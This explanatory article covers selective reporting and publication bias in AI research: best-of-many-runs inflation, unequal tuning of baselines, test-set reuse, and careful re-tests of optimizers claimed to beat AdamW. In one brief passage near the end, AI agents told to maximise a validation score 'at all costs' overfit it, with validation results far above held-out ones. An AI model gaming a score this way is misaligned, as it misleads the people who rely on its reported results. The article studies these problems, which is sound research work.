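# Selective reporting and the credibility of negative results in AI research

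## What selective reporting is and why AI research is prone to it

Selective reporting is the practice of publishing some of a study's results and leaving out others because of how they turned out. Statisticians have studied it for more than sixty years, mostly in medicine and the social sciences. The subject is newer in artificial intelligence (AI) research, where it matters because outsiders learn what a method or model can do largely from results that its developers chose to publish.

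Suppose a team has devised a new optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters (its internal numbers) during training. To test it, the team trains the same model forty times with variants of the optimizer, and each time is called a run. Some runs differ in their settings, such as the size of the step the optimizer takes at each update. Searching for the settings that work best is called tuning. Other runs differ only in the seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the training examples. The team scores each trained model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and compares its score with that of a baseline, here the standard optimizer that most people already use. Three of the forty runs beat the baseline, and the team writes a paper about only those three.

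Every number in that paper may be correct, and a reader still cannot tell whether the new optimizer is better. It may be better with the right settings, which the three reported runs had, or it may be slightly worse than the old one and the three runs were lucky, since scores vary from seed to seed. The thirty-seven missing runs would do much to distinguish these cases, because the best of many noisy scores rises with the number of attempts whatever the merit of the method. If the team ran the standard optimizer only once, with settings copied from an old paper, they also gave the new optimizer thirty-nine more chances to score well. Picking good settings is a legitimate part of developing a method, but readers need to know how much of it the team did, and whether they did it for both optimizers.

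### Positive and negative results

*Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) defines positive and negative results in terms of a null hypothesis, the default assumption that a statistical test is used to challenge. In empirical machine learning, the usual null hypothesis is that a proposed method does not predict significantly better than existing methods on a relevant set of problems. A positive result overturns this assumption, and a negative result fails to. The three published runs of the invented optimizer look like a positive result, but all forty runs together might well be a negative one.

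The same paper divides negative results by the age of the method. In a novel-method negative result, a newly proposed method does not beat the best existing ones. In an existing-method negative result, an established method does worse than people expected, as when a replication falls short or someone finds a specific way the method fails. Karl and colleagues think negative results about existing methods are easier to publish, and their best examples are of this kind. In 1994 Yoshua Bengio and co-workers described vanishing gradients, a fading of the training signal in networks that process long sequences. Three years later other researchers designed a new kind of network, long short-term memory, to avoid this problem. The discovery of adversarial examples, tiny changes to an image that make a network misclassify it, likewise started a line of research on robustness.

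Karl and colleagues want more negative results published, mainly to reduce waste. A team that never hears of a dead end may spend months of work and expensive computing repeating it. They also blame the reward system, in which a researcher who carefully re-tests old methods is less likely to be published than one who proposes a new method with a slightly higher score. As a result, few people re-test old methods, and risky ideas look unattractive from the start. Karl and colleagues do not want negative results to make up most of the literature, and they concede that the average paper with an improvement probably has more impact than the average paper without one.

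A newer argument is that publication bias also limits AI systems that learn from published papers. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes how a model trained on a literature with few failed experiments can learn little about how ideas fail. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) draws the practical conclusion that failed experiments are now worth publishing.

One objection to negative results is that nobody can be sure why a method failed. The team may have tuned it badly, tried it on the wrong problem, or written faulty code. Karl and colleagues answer that positive results are open to the same doubts, since a tiny improvement may also come from one lucky setting or a convenient choice of datasets. That is fair, but positive and negative claims carry different burdens of proof. One good setting is enough to show that a method can work, whereas a claim that it cannot work is only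 as strong as the range of settings tested.

The formal definition also groups together situations that call for different responses. An idea has failed when the code is correct, the tuning is adequate, the test is precise enough to detect the expected gain, and the gain does not appear.

A failed implementation is weak evidence against the idea behind it. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to doing research with AI agents, describes an agent that ran out of memory while testing a method and concluded that the method "doesn't scale". A closer look showed that the program was building a large matrix it did not need. With that step replaced, the method ran and clearly beat the baseline. If the agent's first conclusion had gone into a table of failed approaches, it would have been a false negative that looked credible.

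An inconclusive test is different again. Suppose scores on a benchmark vary between seeds with a standard deviation of two points, and the new method is expected to add one point. With three runs of each method, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 1.6 points, so the experiment would be unlikely to detect a real gain of that size. It would take about thirty-two runs of each method for a one-point difference to be two standard errors from zero. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that a finding of no significant difference is not evidence that two things are equivalent, and that an inconclusive experiment should stay on record as inconclusive, with a note of what measurement would resolve it.

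*Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) asks for negative papers to include the original expectation, the controls, the conditions under which the method fails and evidence for the cause, with code and failed cases where possible. Readers need roughly this information to judge whether the idea was bad or the implementation had a bug.

### Publication bias and the file drawer

Publication bias is the distortion of a literature that arises when positive results are more likely to be published than negative ones. Theodore Sterling raised the problem in 1959, in a paper on how publication decisions affect the conclusions people draw from significance tests. Rosenthal (1979) gave it a lasting image in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of a false positive when no effect exists. On the most extreme view, Rosenthal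 wrote, the journals hold the 5% of studies that were false positives, and laboratory file drawers hold the other 95%.

Rosenthal could not examine the unpublished studies, so he calculated how many studies with no effect it would take to cancel a published finding. *Publication Bias and File-drawer Problem* (2008) recounts that he and Donald Rubin reviewed 345 studies of how one person's expectations influence another and calculated that it would take 65,122 such studies to cancel the result. They thought it unlikely that so many unpublished studies existed. A commentator in the same journal issue gave a counterexample suggesting that the figure was far too large.

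The weakness of Rosenthal's formula is its assumption that the hidden studies average zero. Suppose 1,000 studies test an effect that does not exist, and journals publish only the 50 that pass a one-sided 5% threshold by luck. Because the highest results have been removed, the remaining 950 average slightly below zero, just enough to cancel the 50. Yet when applied to the 50 published studies, the formula calls for about 3,900 hidden ones, so a reader who trusted it would wrongly conclude that the effect was robust.

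Directly measuring how many studies go unpublished requires a list of every study that was run. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, used the records of Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences, a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation. The programme runs survey experiments for researchers who win a competition for places. It reviews each proposal beforehand and requires a sample large enough to detect the effect in question, which rules out the usual explanation that the unpublished studies were simply worse. Franco and colleagues traced 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012 by searching for papers and contacting the researchers behind more than a hundred studies for which the search found nothing. About 60% of the studies with strong results had been published, compared with 20% of those with null results.

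Franco and colleagues found that researchers had never written up 65% of the null results. Among the studies that were written up, the strength of the results was not significantly related to publication. Of 26 researchers who had dropped a null result and replied in detail, 15 said they saw no prospect of publishing it and nine had moved on to other projects. Two had eventually published papers supporting their original hypothesis, using smaller and less representative samples. Editors may therefore reject few null results because few are submitted. Scientific American's *Social Sciences Suffer from Severe Publication Bias* reports that Daniele Fanelli, who studies publication bias, thought the true problem was very likely larger. It adds that studies with weaker designs than these probably have even lower publication rates.

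*Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) argues that publication bias is just the ordinary false positive rate of any science that uses statistics, and that unpublished studies contain the matching false negatives. The argument has some force when each study runs one planned test, because the error rate is then known. It fails for the invented optimizer, because readers can't work out the error rate from a paper that reports only the best three of forty runs.

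The fields that develop computational methods were slow to examine selective reporting in their own work. Boulesteix and colleagues (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, surveyed 43 papers that introduced new methods and found no negative conclusions. They imagined ten teams trying the same promising idea, which does not work. Eight teams get disappointing results and don't report them, one gets a good result by luck, and one adjusts the method until it gets a good result, so the literature contains two successes and none of the failures.

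Karl and colleagues credit a further paper by Boulesteix and co-workers, from 2015, with the first formal account of publication bias in research of this kind. It remarked that the topic had gone almost undiscussed there, although statisticians knew it well from medicine. On its definition, bias is present when

Pr(published | success, sensible idea, sound design) > Pr(published | no success, sensible idea, sound design).

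The two conditions on idea and design matter because a journal is right to reject a senseless or badly run study. The 2015 paper added that a flawed design, such as one that omits the strongest competitor, makes apparent success more likely. A journal that selects for success therefore also indirectly selects for flawed designs.

### Runs, papers and releases

Results in AI research go unreported when a team decides which runs to include in a paper, when authors and reviewers decide which papers are published, and when an organisation decides which findings to release. Conditions particular to the field make it easier to omit results at each of these stages.

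Selective reporting is easier when experiments are quick and inexpensive to repeat. A psychologist who wants another forty participants must recruit and pay them, but another trial with a language model takes seconds and costs pennies, as Vaccaro (2026) notes in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. Vaccaro adds that readers of the finished paper cannot see which prompts and models were tried and abandoned. To show how much these choices can affect a result, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to drift towards a number one has just seen, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices. Depending on the combination, the models anchored strongly, did not anchor, or moved the opposite way. The test measured the opportunity for selective reporting, not how often researchers do it. Vaccaro also notes that ordinary benchmarks leave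 less freedom than behavioural experiments because the test set and scoring rule are fixed. The optimizer team could still choose the settings, seeds and baseline, though it could not change the benchmark's questions.

Medicine has a partial remedy in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register that opened in 2000 and now has more than half a million entries. If a registered trial never leads to a paper, people can see from the register that the paper is missing. Machine learning has no comparable practice. Preregistration, or recording the hypothesis and the planned analysis before the results are known, has not caught on, and Karl and colleagues attribute this partly to the speed of the field and the flexibility that researchers want.

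At the level of whole papers, the pressure to report selectively comes from the state of the art, the best known score on a benchmark. Conference guidelines ask reviewers to weigh novelty, significance and relevance. Karl and colleagues argue that because these are hard to judge and a score is easy to read, the score becomes a stand-in for them. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* reports that students and early-career researchers hesitate to report a negative result when they believe that a paper without a top score will fail. *Reproducibility: The New Frontier in AI Governance* (2025) adds that failures take time to write up and earn few citations. Franco and colleagues found the same anticipation among social scientists. Nobody can repeat their count for machine learning as a whole, because there is no list of the experiments that researchers began.

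Companies now do much of the work in AI research, and a company that trains a model also runs most of the early tests on it, writes the report and sells the product. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of research computing budgets that went to the final training of released models: 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, unreleased models and other work. The published models therefore come at the end of a long search that outsiders mostly do not see, though most of the unseen work is not suppressed discovery and much of it would interest nobody.

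Evidence that companies hold back findings because of their content is thinner and comes mainly from journalists' unnamed sources. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) relays a Financial Times report, based on seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting and made research harder to publish. Stricter vetting is selective reporting only if welcome findings pass more easily than unwelcome ones. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* excerpts a WIRED story containing a more direct allegation against OpenAI. Four people told WIRED that the company had grown reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the scope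 of its economic research team.

An OpenAI report on business use of its products is a counter-example. As Fortune (2026) reported in August 2026, it showed no correlation between a company's use of AI and its revenue per employee, and it included a graph in which total enterprise usage flattened in the last months of 2025. It is hard to say whether the report is typical without a list of everything the researchers set out to study, like the one Franco and colleagues had.

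## How reporting the best of many runs inflates a result

Suppose the invented optimizer is exactly as good as the standard one, and its forty runs differ only by luck. The best run will still look like an improvement, by an amount that depends on the number of runs and how much their scores vary.

### The best of N identical runs

The best of N runs scores x or less only if every one of the N runs does. If a single run has probability F(x) of scoring x or less, and the runs are independent, then

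Pr(best of N ≤ x) = F(x)^N.

Let F(x) be the probability that a single run scores x or lower. If F(x) is about 0.966, the probability that twenty independent runs all score x or lower is about one half, because 0.966 multiplied by itself twenty times is about 0.5. If scores roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, this x is 1.82 standard deviations above the mean. The average best score is slightly higher, at 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, because the best run is occasionally far ahead of the rest.

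| Runs | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Apparent gain if the standard deviation is 0.5 points | Apparent gain if it is 2 points | Chance of beating a single run of an identical baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 | 2.3 | 83% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.93 | 3.7 | 95% |
| 40 | 2.16 | 1.08 | 4.3 | 98% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 5.0 | 99% |

When the standard deviation between seeds is 0.5 points, a method identical to its baseline appears 0.93 points better on average if a team compares the best of twenty runs of the method with an average run of the baseline. If the team runs the baseline only once, each of the twenty-one runs is equally likely to score highest, so the new method wins twenty times in twenty-one. A company inflates its result in the same way when it tries several private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and publishes the best score.

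A standard deviation of half a point between seeds is realistic for some current work. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained language models to write code, with three seeds each, and found standard deviations below 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and roughly 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. The standard deviations were larger in *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents tried to improve a smaller language model. Most were between one and three points, and the largest was 6.9.

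In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured this inflation on 1,965 tabular datasets using AUC, a score that is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. For random forests, which rely on random choices, reporting the best seed raised the average score by 0.012 with five seeds and by 0.026 with a hundred. The second gain is about 2.2 times the first, as expected if scores are normally distributed across seeds. Logistic regression, which reaches the same solution whatever the seed, gained nothing.

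The formula overstates the inflation when the runs' errors are correlated. Roth also chose the best of up to eleven different algorithms by their test scores, and the inflation stayed at 0.013 regardless of how many algorithms were compared. Roth attributes this to the algorithms learning the same patterns from the same data, which makes eleven of them equivalent to little more than one independent draw.

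In practice the candidates are rarely identical, and the top scorer is partly better and partly lucky. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, describe the mixture with two quantities: s, the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality, and e, the standard deviation of the error in measuring each one. If the errors are independent, the share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real is, on average,

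s² / (s² + e²).

When the two spreads are equal, half of the lead is luck. A small test makes e, the spread due to luck, large. Hu and Tang had language models repeatedly propose four rewrites of their own instructions and keep the best one if it beat the current version. When the models chose using 16 questions, the final score on those questions exceeded accuracy on 600 other questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

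### How far to believe a reported win

Hidden attempts also make a reported win weaker evidence that a method works. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 ideas work and a team tests each idea once. Its experiments detect a working idea 80% of the time (80% power) and have a 5% false-positive rate. The team reports wins for 80 of the 100 ideas that work and 45 of the 900 that don't, so 80 of its 125 reported wins, or 64%, are true.

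Now suppose the team tries every idea five times, independently, and reports a win if any try succeeds. A working idea fails all five times with probability 0.2^5, or 0.03%, so practically all 100 working ideas produce a win. A useless idea produces at least one false positive with probability 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%, so about 204 useless ideas also produce a win. About 100 of the 304 reported wins, or 33%, are true. With twenty tries per idea, the share of true wins is 15%, not much above the 10% that a reader would have assumed before hearing of any win.

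*Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* gives the general rule in terms of odds:

odds after a reported win = odds before × (power / false-positive rate).

A positive result from a single test multiplies the odds that an idea works by 16, but a positive result picked from five tries, with the others unreported, multiplies them by only 4.4. John Ioannidis's 2005 paper *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* gives this rule with an extra term for analyses that researchers present as findings only because of bias. *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* objects that a low share of true findings can also arise from sound practice. If only 5% of ideas work, 49% of positive results are true even when the team runs one test per idea with 90% power. A low rate of successful reproduction is therefore not enough to show that researchers reported selectively.

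The one-in-ten share is illustrative, and the results depend heavily on it. The calculation also assumes that every idea either works or doesn't, and that the five tries are independent. Tries that share test questions or a single baseline run would tend to go wrong together, so fewer than 23% of useless ideas would produce a false win. Readers are in the same position whether one team makes all five tries and reports only the best, or five teams each test the idea once and only the winners publish, as in the example of Boulesteix and colleagues.

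The damage comes from hiding the number of tries. If the team had announced five tries and required each to pass a 1% threshold instead of a 5% one, useless ideas would win about 5% of the time, as they did with a single test. Working ideas would still win about 98% of the time, if the test is one-sided and its errors are normally distributed. About 69% of reported wins would then be true, slightly more than with one try, because five tries provide more data.

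### Unequal tuning and other choices

A new method can also beat its baseline unfairly without any luck. If the team tunes the new optimizer but copies the standard one's settings from an old paper, the new one may win with any seed and on any test questions because its settings suit the task and the baseline's do not. The gain is real, but the team attributes it to the optimizer instead of the tuning. To expose this error, someone would have to tune the baseline just as thoroughly, as researchers later did when they re-tested published optimizers.

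Unequal tuning can matter more than lucky seeds because settings usually affect scores more than seeds do. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compared algorithms for control tasks and found that scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of cases. In continuous control, the ranking of the algorithms still depended on the tuning budget after their scores had begun to level off.

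Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Show Your Work* that which of two methods scores higher can depend on how many tuning trials each gets. They tuned logistic regression and a neural network to classify the sentiment of text. With fewer than ten trials each, logistic regression had the higher expected score on the data used for tuning. With more trials, the neural network did. Dodge and colleagues argue that if a method wins with the smaller tuning budget, the claim that it is better still holds, since more tuning could only help it. If the method with the larger budget wins, the cause may be the method, the budget or both.

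Giving both methods the same number of trials helps but doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Researchers may already know which settings suit a familiar method, and a trial of one method may take far more computation than a trial of another. Systems can also apply the same time limit differently. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) compared three systems that build machine-learning models automatically and gave each the same nominal time limit. Two treated it as a hard limit, while the paper's own system used it only to decide whether to start another round of work, so it could run over. This flawed comparison produced extreme levels of statistical significance, which indicate that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that the comparison was fair.

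A third way teams can inflate a result is through their choice of dataset, metric or stopping point. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, for example, the final models produced by the agent Claude Code beat the starting model by 5.5 points on coding and 1.4 on medicine, averaged over three seeds, but lost 6.7 points on mathematics and smaller amounts on science and finance. The paper reported all five results. If it had reported only coding, the result would have looked impressive even though the number was accurate.

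Teams can also choose which metric to report. In Roth's experiments, changing the metric changed the ranking of models on 31% of datasets. A team that can choose among three datasets and three metrics has nine chances of a false positive. If these were independent, at least one would occur 37% of the time at a 5% threshold. The actual figure is lower when scores on related metrics move together, as they usually do. A model's score also rises and falls during training, so a team can keep the version with the highest test score. Roth found that using test data to decide when to stop training raised AUC by 0.008 on average.

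### Scoring the winner on fresh data

Picking the best run is a legitimate way to build a system, but reporting the same score that was used to pick it is misleading. Researchers therefore divide their data into three parts. The model learns from the training set, and the team compares settings and seeds on the validation set, then scores the chosen model on the test set. Luck with the validation questions does not carry over to the test score, because the test questions were not used to choose the model. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) advises keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, recommends having several test sets for a series of contests, so that after each round the organisers can use the old one as a validation set.

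Hu and Tang checked the remedy in their self-rewriting models by scoring the first and the current instructions on 64 questions not used in the selection. This removed the average bias, but single estimates were still off by about six points, so a fresh test also has to be large.

Retesting the best model on new questions supports a narrower claim than many papers make. If the best of twenty trained models really is better than the other nineteen, it will do well on new questions too, and a company can honestly release it with its new score. But that score still overstates how well the optimizer would work for someone who trains a model once. To support a claim about the optimizer, researchers need to train models with new seeds and test them on new questions.

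Selecting changes by score can improve a system even when the scores measure progress poorly. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), a procedure that kept the best-scoring change at each step accepted some false improvements. Over thirty runs, its final systems still improved by 7.04 points on held-out data, compared with 7.02 for the paper's own, more cautious procedure. Hu and Tang also found that stricter rules for accepting a change did not beat the simple rule over whole runs.

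Tuning sometimes ends with a worse system than it started with. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed large collections of tuning runs, excluding those in which tuning had barely helped. In about 60% of the remaining runs, the setting with the best validation score did at least as well on test data as any setting that had led earlier in the search. In about 10%, it did worse on test data than the first setting tried. A team can detect this before publishing by using a separate test set.

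The textbook defence is harder to maintain when a whole field shares one test set. Thousands of teams see scores on the same questions and build on whatever scored well, so the test set gradually becomes a validation set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) demonstrated this kind of overfitting in an experiment, and noted that the only safe approach previously known was to collect fresh data each time.

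Two studies from 2019 found less damage from reusing test sets than many had feared. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had used for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point of progress on the old ImageNet test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one. Overfitting should have hurt the newest models most, since they came after the most tuning on the old images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. Roth cites the same drop as evidence that reuse had inflated the old scores. The steady ranking counts against that reading but doesn't rule it out, because reuse could have inflated every model's score equally.

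The other study, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, avoided the problem of harder questions. It used 120 competitions on the website Kaggle, which shows entrants their scores on one part of a test set and picks the winner on another. The two scores generally agreed closely, and even among the best entries, any overfitting typically raised the first score by less than one percentage point. Most of the exceptions were competitions with very small test sets or test sets that the organisers had not split at random. Roelofs and colleagues suggested 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

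Newer experiments support the finding, though the effect was sometimes small. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert trained 36,000 models and compared choosing among thirty settings by test score with choosing by validation score. Using the test set raised scores by only 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on a small benchmark for detecting paraphrases. The two methods often chose the same setting. Rankings barely changed, but every model had been tuned the same way. A leaderboard that mixed the two methods would favour models tuned on the test set.

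Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, suggest that searching for a good model may not overfit because successful recipes are too short to carry much information about particular questions. They let an AI agent search for a good model, then passed its recipe to a fresh agent in at most 32 or 64 tokens (word fragments). The second agent largely matched the first without seeing the validation set. But agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) similarly found that a deliberate attacker can mislead leaderboards that combine several tasks. It left open whether ordinary development will stay reliable as leaderboards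 reveal more detail.

All this concerns whether a shared test set still ranks finished models correctly. It does not explain why one model ranks above another, and an advantage from extra tuning would remain on a new test set.

### Reporting the size of the search

To address this gap, Dodge and colleagues proposed in *Show Your Work* that researchers publish the expected best validation score for each number of trials, instead of only the best score they found. A team that tried fifty settings at random can use those fifty scores to estimate the average best score from one, five or twenty trials, without running any more.

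Suppose four trials scored 70, 72, 74 and 80. The expected score of one trial is their average, 74. To estimate the expected best score of two trials, Dodge and colleagues' formula averages the higher score over all pairs of draws, including pairs that draw the same trial twice, and gives 76.0. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that allowing such repeats makes the estimate too low on average. Using only pairs of different trials gives 76.7. In one of their simulations, the original formula gave the wrong winner when the number of trials approached the full sample of 25.

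At the time, few papers reported enough information for readers to attempt such a calculation. Dodge and colleagues checked fifty papers from a 2018 conference on language processing and found that 74% reported the best settings, 10% the number of trials and 8% the range of settings searched. For one published question-answering model, they estimated that a newcomer choosing settings at random would need 55 trials, or about 18 days on one graphics processor, to expect to match the published score.

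For the invented optimizer, the curve would start at the average of all forty runs. If the two optimizers were equally good and equally tuned, the standard optimizer's curve would match it apart from noise, and the apparent gain would disappear at every budget. Readers could also see when one side had received more trials, and could then demand stronger evidence. But the method requires a complete record of the trials. Dodge and colleagues re-examined published models and suspected that the developers had tuned them by hand, in which case the number of trials is unknown unless someone recorded it.

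## Published methods tested again with equal tuning

Few papers include a complete record of their trials, but other researchers can still check how much of a published gain came from tuning. They tune the new method and its baseline by the same procedure, rerun both and measure how much of the gain remains.

Re-testing a published method with equal tuning measures the combined effect of everything that was wrong with the original comparison. The result doesn't show whether the problem was a poorly tuned baseline or a lucky random seed, or whether the original paper left out other experiments. Researchers have run large re-tests of optimizers for language models and of reinforcement learning methods meant to improve reasoning.

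### AdamW and its rivals

To train a language model, a program repeatedly measures the loss, a number for how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. It then calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. These rates of change form the gradient. The simplest optimizer moves every parameter against its gradient, with one step size for all of them. AdamW, the usual choice, adapts the step to each parameter. It keeps a running average m of the parameter's recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. Leaving aside a correction that matters mainly early in training, it updates a parameter θ by the rule

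new θ = (1 − ηλ)θ − η · m / (√v + ε).

Dividing by √v prevents oversized steps for parameters with large gradients. The learning rate η sets the overall step size, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The factor (1 − ηλ) shrinks the parameter slightly at every step, which is called weight decay.

In *Navigating LLM Valley*, Ranganath (2026) attributes AdamW's popularity to its strong results across many language models, whose parts can have gradients of very different sizes. AdamW therefore became the default baseline for new optimizers. A faster optimizer would be valuable because pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, accounted for over 95% of the cost of training DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model.

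That figure comes from *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough re-test of these optimizers. The paper lists ten optimizers that were claimed to be faster than AdamW. Eight were said to be twice as fast, one three times and one 1.4 times. Yet hardly any developers of large models had switched to them.

Weak baselines partly explained the claimed speedups. Several of the papers took AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. When Wen and colleagues trained a model of about 100 million parameters with this recipe, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. Unequal tuning alone could therefore account for a claimed twofold speedup.

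### How the optimizer re-test worked

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the models on one to eight times as much text as the common "Chinchilla" guideline of about 20 tokens per parameter.

They tuned in three stages. In the first, they tried a grid of values for each optimizer setting in turn, holding the others fixed, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They cycled through the settings until no change met that threshold. For AdamW this covered eight settings, including the learning rate, weight decay and batch size (how much text the model processes per update). They repeated the search for six combinations of model size and data. In the second stage, they tuned six more combinations, searching only the settings whose best values had shifted with scale.

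Full searches at 1.2 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so in the third stage they fitted a formula to the earlier results and used it to predict good settings. To check the formula, they ran a full search for AdamW at that size, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. They don't describe a similar check for the rival optimizers, so AdamW's settings at the largest size are the best verified. Searching one setting at a time can also miss settings that work well only in combination.

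Wen and colleagues measured speed by how much training text AdamW would need to match a rival's loss. A speedup of 1.4 means AdamW would need 1.4 times as much. The table shows the results for the five re-tested optimizers from their list of claims.

| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | Speedup up to about 0.5 billion parameters | Speedup at 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2 | about 1.3 | about 1.1 |
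| Soap | 1.4 | about 1.3 | about 1.1 |
| Mars | 2 | below 1.2 (average for its type) | – |
| Cautious AdamW | 2 | below 1.2 (average for its type) | – |
| Sophia | 2 | none of significance | – |

No optimizer exceeded 1.4 in the main results. The best ones, including Muon and Soap, treat each block of parameters as a matrix and transform its gradient as a whole, while AdamW handles each parameter separately. They did outperform AdamW, but by less as the models grew. At 1.2 billion parameters, NAdamW, a small modification of AdamW from 2016, did about as well as Muon and Soap. The lower loss also didn't improve results on ten standard benchmarks at that size. After training on eight times the Chinchilla amount of data, the AdamW model averaged 67.2% and the Muon model 67.0%.

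The ranking of optimizers also depended on when in training the researchers compared them. In these runs the learning rate falls towards zero near the end of training, and as it falls, the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times. Researchers who compare them partway through can therefore pick the wrong one. The ranking changed with the amount of data too. Muon did best with one to four times the Chinchilla amount, but Soap and another matrix method, Kron, overtook it at eight times.

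Giving every optimizer the same settings would also have been unfair. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, whose update rule is similar. In one comparison, doubling Soap's learning rate from its best value erased its lead over Mars.

Soap's inventors had tuned their AdamW baseline separately, and their claimed 1.4-fold gain came closest to what the re-test found. Sophia's inventors had also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training text, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than it is with properly shuffled text. Their baseline was therefore well tuned only for a faulty set-up, and the twofold gain they reported did not carry over to a sound one. Someone who saw only the original claim and the failed re-test might have suspected selective reporting, but a bug in the data loader was the more likely cause.

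Even with equal tuning, two groups that set out to be fair ranked the same optimizers differently. In a benchmark published at about the same time as Wen and colleagues' study, Semenov and co-workers found that Mars and AdEMAMix, another AdamW variant, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues think the main reason for the difference is batch size. Semenov's group did its most careful tuning with batches of at most 100,000 tokens, which favour methods that average out noise, while Wen's group used batches of at least 400,000. Wen's group also tried higher learning rates and tuned Muon's more finely.

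### Muon at larger scale

The largest model Wen and colleagues trained had 1.2 billion parameters, far fewer than the models companies sell. Extrapolating from 16 runs, they predicted that Muon would perform slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. However, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models that companies pretrained with Muon. This is some evidence against the prediction, because these companies pay for their own computing and have little reason to choose a slower optimizer, but it is not a controlled comparison.

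Three of the four researchers who ran the re-test later found a way to keep more of Muon's advantage. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) replaced weight decay with Hyperball, a rule that holds the overall size of each weight matrix and of each update constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, this raised Muon's speedup over AdamW from about 10% to between 20% and 30%, and the speedup grew with longer training. The earlier decline therefore came at least partly from using Muon with ordinary weight decay rather than from Muon's core idea.

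The follow-up's results call for caution for two reasons. First, Hyperball also helps Adam. On a public benchmark, AdamW needed 5,625 steps to reach a given loss, and Adam with Hyperball reached a slightly lower loss in 4,875. Some of improved Muon's advantage over ordinary AdamW therefore comes from Hyperball. Second, the new method also did better in the follow-up's largest test, at 8 billion parameters, but the team chose the settings for both sides by hand. The team had criticised others for this in its first paper, though a full search at this size would have been very expensive.

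Even with careful tuning, researchers must decide what to hold equal. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) trained pairs of small language and vision models with Muon and AdamW from the same starting points. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs. With equal training time, AdamW did better on language, because Muon's extra matrix calculations took up more than half the time. Wen and colleagues had measured training by the amount of text instead of time, reasoning that good software can keep this overhead below 10%. Muon was also more sensitive to careless tuning. With one setting drawn at random from each optimizer's pool, it fell 13.7% short of the best result on the study's measure, compared with 7.5% for AdamW.

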